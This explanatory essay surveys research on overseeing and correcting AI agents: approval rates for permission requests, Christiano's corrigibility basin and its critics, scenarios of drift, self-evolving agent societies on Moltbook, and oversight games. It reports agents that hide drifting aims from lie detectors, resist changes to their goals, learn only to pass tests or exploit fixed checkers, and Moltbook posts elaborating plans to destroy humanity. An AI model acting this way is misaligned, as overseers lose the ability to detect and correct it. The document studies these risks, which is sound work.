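The agent learns even less from approvals. According to Anthropic, users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, so an answer carries at most 0.19 bits on average. They reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so a decision about a plan can carry up to 0.96 bits. But plans leave out details, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that somebody who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in a later command. It recommends judging oversight by how many faults people detect, how much time and effort this takes and how well they recover from failures, rather than by whether there is an approval step.

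Whether the observed interruptions are frequent enough depends on how fast errors grow. Suppose that interruptions come at random and each one removes the error completely. By the formula for random checks, interrupting 9% of turns keeps the mean squared error finite only if errors grow by less than 4.8% per turn. At 5% of turns, the limit is 2.6%. Users may do better than random because they interrupt when they notice a problem. Neither of Anthropic's studies measures the growth rate. An interruption corrects the task in progress but may not change what the model has learned.

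In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, so people now see fewer of these requests. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. The two groups may have differed in other ways. A blind spot in the classifier would affect everyone who relies on it.

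Irreversible actions are rare enough for a person to check. At a rate of 0.8%, the office assistant would take 80 a day, and the employee has time for 100 checks. But if she spotted dangerous commands no better than the testers did, she would approve 86% of them. The agent could avoid this problem by asking her what she would do before it proposes anything, as in the theory of irreversible mistakes, because many of the testers who approved a dangerous command would probably never have typed it.

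## Can the need for correction fall to zero?

Overseers tire and overlook things, so they would welcome an agent that eventually needed no correction. If the target is fixed and the agent keeps what it learns, the overseer can stop correcting it at some point. Researchers disagree about whether this is also true of agents that keep changing themselves.

### An agent that helps with its own repair

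Suppose the office assistant believes the refund limit is $53 when it is $50. If it only wants to apply its own rules, it will pass the $53 on to every later version of itself. But if it wants to do what the employee wants, it has a reason to check the figure with her, because it knows she would prefer the right limit, whatever that is.

Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) builds a general argument on this difference. He calls an agent *corrigible*, in a broad sense, if it helps people find out whether they built the right system, fix its mistakes and stay in control of it. Such an agent's initial preferences only have to be close enough to the right ones that it wants its remaining errors corrected. It will then help to remove them and to build successors that are more corrigible still. Christiano calls the set of good enough starting points a broad *basin of attraction*, and compares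 the agent to somebody walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam.

In control theory this is the stable case, in which errors shrink by themselves, but here it holds only within a region. Let r be the distance from the target to the edge of that region. Suppose each update multiplies the agent's deviation by a factor a, which is below one, and adds a shock of at most B. An agent that starts inside is sure to stay inside if

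B ≤ (1 − a)r.

For a = 0.9, the agent is certain to stay in the region only if no shock exceeds a tenth of the distance from the target to the edge. For a = 0.99, the limit is a hundredth, so even a wide region gives little protection if the pull towards the target is weak. If larger shocks are possible, however rare, the agent eventually leaves. If each update has a one-in-10,000 chance of pushing it out, an assistant that updates itself every night has an even chance of leaving within 19 years.

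Christiano's agent still needs the employee because it learns the right limit from her, but she might no longer have to look for faults. The agent might also ask fewer and fewer questions, as agents with a mentor do under strong assumptions.

Christiano calls his argument informal and grants several exceptions. Some small changes would push an agent out of the basin, so developers have to choose designs in which such changes are unlikely. An agent that accepts correction only because it shares its overseer's long-term goals is outside the basin, because a slight difference in goals would make them opponents. A learned willingness to be corrected can also fail in unfamiliar situations, like anything else an agent learns.

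It may be easier to make an agent accept corrections than seek them. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) addresses the problem that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to resist changes to that goal. Its method scores each action by how well that action would have served the original goal if the agent had rejected all updates, so the agent gains nothing by blocking an update. The method worked in simple simulated worlds and in language models that received the new goal in their instructions. It keeps the agent open to correction, but the overseer still has to find the errors.

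### Is the basin wide, and will it last?

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses a method from Peng and colleagues, who changed a model's weights in random directions and tested how often harmful requests succeeded. Such measurements suggest that a model stays safe within a region around its original weights, called the "safety basin", but can abruptly become unsafe at the edge. One large update can move the model out of this region, while many small ones might not.

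The name is misleading here because the measurement doesn't show that anything pulls the model back. Without such a pull, small updates add up. If each update covers a hundredth of the distance to the edge, 100 updates in the same direction will reach it, and so will about 10,000 in random directions.

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Jeremy Gillen (2025) expects growing capability to be the bigger problem. He imagines shipbuilders who can test only on a lake, but whose ship must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. They soon find and fix the leaks. Further tests reveal nothing more, although the ship might still break up in a storm. To prevent that, the builders have to understand what waves and rust do to each part.

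Some faults in an AI system could stay invisible until it has run large research projects, redesigned itself and thought hard about its own aims. Gillen gives human examples of such faults. People can follow a habit for years before they examine it and find that they don't agree with it, or have a wish that they never consider until it becomes achievable. Developers can train a model against each bad behaviour they see, but this may only teach it to pass the tests. The growth factor would then be below one in every test and rise above one later.

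In the comments on Gillen's essay, a reader asked why there couldn't be a middle stage in which the agent notices its faults and reports them while it still wants to. Gillen agreed that this could happen when the change is gradual, but he expects many changes to be sudden, because an agent that looks closely at a habit would decide at once whether to keep it. Readers replied that people often give up habits and religious beliefs in stages.

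Christiano had already answered a similar worry from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who feared that an AI might seem corrigible at first but draw extreme conclusions from the same principle once it became more intelligent. Christiano replied that corrigibility would shape the agent's reasoning rather than be a principle it reasons about. He also expects smarter agents to predict their overseers' objections better, though that helps only if they still care about those objections. Neither side has measurements to support its view. Gillen considers this route almost certain to fail, but he bases that estimate on imagined designs that pass every test and go wrong later.

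A wide basin of attraction can also be centred on the wrong values. Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, notes that a corrigible agent moves towards what its overseer wants, but she may be mistaken about her own values. She might, for example, avoid arguments against her moral beliefs. Dai argues that if people and their agents still tend to find the right values together, agents built to learn human values directly would benefit too, and corrigibility would lose its special advantage. One commenter suggested that the basin around human values may be wide in some directions and narrow in others, so people would have to proceed carefully.

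The same problem applies to a result about training without an overseer. In self-rewarding training, a model scores its own answers and learns from the scores. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves an upper bound on the error after repeated rounds, assuming that training can reach the model that does best on the training objective. The remaining error depends on how confident the model stays in its predictions. But the model's own scores define the objective, so an assistant that scores $53 as the right limit could settle on it.

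### Repairs that wear out

In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal describe a future in which correction gradually stops working. Developers give a capable agent a long-term memory, which slowly changes its aims. At first the changes are obvious, and the developers retrain the agent. Later the agent hides them, so the developers turn to lie detectors and adjust the training until the detectors stop firing. The memory keeps growing and the drift returns. Each repair works a little less well than the last, because agents whose faults escape the detectors are never removed.

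Suppose drift adds one percentage point to the assistant's error between repairs. If every repair removes half of the error, the error after each repair settles at 1%. If instead the first repair removes half, and each later one removes nine-tenths of the share that the previous one removed, the error after 20 repairs is 7% and still rising. Repairing more often helps only for a while, because all the repairs the employee could ever make would together shrink an error by a factor of about 360, while the drift has no limit. No fixed rate of correction is enough, so she needs new ways of finding faults.

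In a simple simulation, Clymer and colleagues trained a model for capability and for alignment as measured by a detector, and occasionally pushed it very slightly towards misalignment. Each time the detector reported a fault, training made the model slightly more aligned but the detector slightly less reliable. False alarms also reduced the detector's reliability. This can happen only if training affects the detector, so developers could avoid it by keeping some detectors out of training. But if they still discard every agent that those detectors catch, the agents that escape them will become more common.

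Another of their simulations had a less pessimistic result. Developers repeatedly replaced every misaligned agent they could detect in a population of 10,000. This removed the agents that drifted fastest, so the remaining ones drifted more and more slowly. The aligned share fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds, falling about as much between rounds 100 and 1,000 as between rounds 10 and 100. How fast it fell depended heavily on how many slow-drifting agents there were at the start.

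The usual argument that drift leads to hidden misalignment is that far more goals are compatible with looking aligned than with being aligned. The argument also assumes that training can move a model between aligned goals and goals that only look aligned without hurting its performance, and that long training tends to end in the larger group, the goals that only look aligned. Clymer and colleagues know of no tests of these claims. They cite Qi and colleagues, who found that harmless fine-tuning can remove safety training, and Cundy and colleagues, who found that training against lie detectors makes the detectors less effective. However, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's written reasoning appears mostly benign, although its developers didn't train it to be harmless or honest. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents but might describe more powerful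 ones better.

### Can a closed society of agents stay safe?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, claim to prove that some correction from outside is always necessary. They argue that a society of AI agents can't combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation from human input and unchanging safety. (Moltbook is a social network for AI agents.)

Let S be the human standard of safe behaviour and Θₜ the state of all the agents after t rounds. The society is isolated if its next state depends only on its current state and on chance. Whatever the agents know about S then passes from round to round like a text that people copy from earlier copies. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, gives

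I(S; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(S; Θₜ),

where I, the *mutual information*, measures how much the agents' state reveals about the standard.

The inequality implies that isolated agents can't regain lost information, but not that they lose any, because its two sides can be equal. Agents that copied themselves exactly every night would lose none. Having information about the standard also doesn't make an agent safe, because an agent that knew it perfectly and always violated it would carry as much information as one that always obeyed.

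Wang and colleagues argue that a loss does occur, because the sampling errors behind model collapse can leave rare kinds of safe behaviour out of the next round's training data. Their theorem therefore covers only behaviour that is already rare. It also assumes, without proof, that behaviour with no similar examples in that data becomes less likely on average.

Sampling errors aren't biased towards harm, either. Suppose the assistant refuses scammers 99% of the time, and each new version copies the frequencies in a random sample of the previous version's answers. Eventually, by chance, all the answers become the same. The assistant ends up always refusing in 99% of runs and never refusing in 1%. If the standard is to refuse every time, most runs become safer. A training bias towards harmful answers would change this result, but the information argument doesn't establish that there is one.

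A stored, unchanging copy of the rules prevents the agents from losing the information in it. The company could write down its refund policy once and have a program check each night's training examples against it, without any new human input. The proof doesn't cover such a program, because it assumes that the filter can depend only on the agents' current state. Wang and colleagues propose using a checker with fixed rules, which they count as external, and periodically returning the agents to an earlier version. Their claim therefore doesn't establish that people must keep supplying corrections.

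Stored rules can also miss new kinds of harm, as Wang and colleagues note, and they go out of date when the policy changes. Agents that train against a fixed checker may learn to exploit its gaps, as they do with a fixed reward model.

The team let agents built on Qwen3-8B evolve for 20 rounds in two systems. In the first, a questioner and a solver trained each other. In the second, agents talked and stored summaries in a memory. The team tested both systems with 50 harmful requests, altered to get past safety training, and 817 questions about common falsehoods. Both became easier to attack and less truthful. In the first system, the average harmfulness of the answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. The second lost its resistance to attack more slowly, but its truthfulness declined faster.

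These agents drifted, but the experiment had no comparison group with a fixed checker or fresh human data, so it can't show that isolation was the cause. The decline isn't inevitable either. In *ANCHOR*'s experiments, a Qwen3 model of the same size became harder to attack after training itself without supervision, although it also became more likely to take harmful shortcuts.

On Moltbook, the team found agents that embraced an invented religion called Crustafarianism and others that added details to a plan for destroying human civilization. One bot answered a call to overthrow humanity by repeating the same irrelevant compliment. These examples don't show that the agents grew less safe, because the team selected them without measuring how common such posts were or whether they became more common.

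### When asking less does no harm

Even if the need for correction never reaches zero, an agent may be able to reduce it safely. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, study when an agent that asks less for its own benefit also leaves its overseer no worse off. At each step, the agent proposes an action, and both players choose at the same time:

| | Employee trusts | Employee oversees |
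|---|---|---|
| **Assistant acts** | the action goes ahead | the action goes ahead |
| **Assistant asks** | the action goes ahead | she can approve it, replace it or switch the assistant off |

The employee can't stop an assistant that acts without asking, so her safety depends on its willingness to ask. The guarantee has two conditions:

- The game has a *potential*, Φ. When one player alone changes behaviour, that player's expected total reward changes by exactly as much as Φ.
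- Apart from Φ, the employee's reward contains a part, U, that doesn't fall when the assistant acts instead of asking. This excludes cases in which she benefits from the asking itself.

If the assistant stops asking in some situation, the changes are

assistant: ΔΦ  employee: ΔΦ + ΔU, with ΔU ≥ 0.

So if the assistant gains 2, Φ has risen by 2, and the employee gains at least 2.

The conditions already assume a great deal of alignment. The simplest way to meet them is to give both players the same reward, so that anything that benefits one benefits the other. Overman and Bayati also allow each player a private reward of at most κ per step on top of the shared one. The employee may then lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. For κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is 4, or 400 times the largest private reward for one step.

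In a game where the players share a reward that penalizes unsafe actions, asking and overseeing, safe play requires some minimum amount of oversight, if complete safety is possible at all. That minimum is zero only if the agent's own choices are already safe. In one simulation, an agent learned a route across a grid before the researchers added lava to the grid. After further training, the agent no longer entered the lava, but the players still intervened on 28.2% of steps.

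In another test, two language models played the agent and the human in tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training, the agent asked for help at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones. It learned when to ask from simulated penalties, so its mistakes did no damage. Its underlying behaviour also stayed fixed, whereas an assistant that updates itself every night could start making mistakes in situations where it has learned not to ask.

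### What evidence would settle the question?

Researchers could test the basin argument by planting faults of different sizes in copies of a self-updating agent, including some faults that the agent can notice but the usual tests can't detect. If the agents report or lose the small faults while the large ones grow, the width of the basin is the size at which faults begin to grow. Researchers would have to repeat the test with each more capable model because, if Gillen's objection is right, the basin will shrink or disappear as agents gain ability and freedom.

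To test the scenario of failing repairs, researchers could plant and repair the same kind of fault many times, measuring what remains with a detector not used in the repairs. If the twentieth repair worked as well as the first, the scenario would be much less plausible. To test the claim about isolated societies, they could run the same society with no checker, with a fixed checker, and with fresh human answers.

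The agents shouldn't be the only judges of the results. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) had six language models repeatedly rewrite their own standing instructions, in 54 runs. Honesty, clarity and curiosity remained among their stated values, even in a GPT-4o run with 101 versions. But this finding is about what the instructions contained, not how the models behaved, and the models' weights never changed.

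The two Claude models declared themselves finished in all 18 runs, while GPT-4o did so in one of nine. Stroganov then had models compare answers written under the old and new instructions, without telling them which was which. GPT-4o had no consistent preference in any of 20 comparisons. GPT-5.1 preferred the old version eight times and the new one three times, and had no consistent preference in the other seven. Both models had earlier approved all these changes as improvements.

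A clean record would also take a long time to become convincing. To show with 95% confidence that an agent's chance of leaving the basin is below one in 10,000 per update, researchers need about 30,000 updates without a failure. An assistant that updates itself every night would take 82 years to complete that many. A thousand copies could do it in a month, but copies of the same model may share the same weaknesses. An agent that hid its faults would also produce a clean record.
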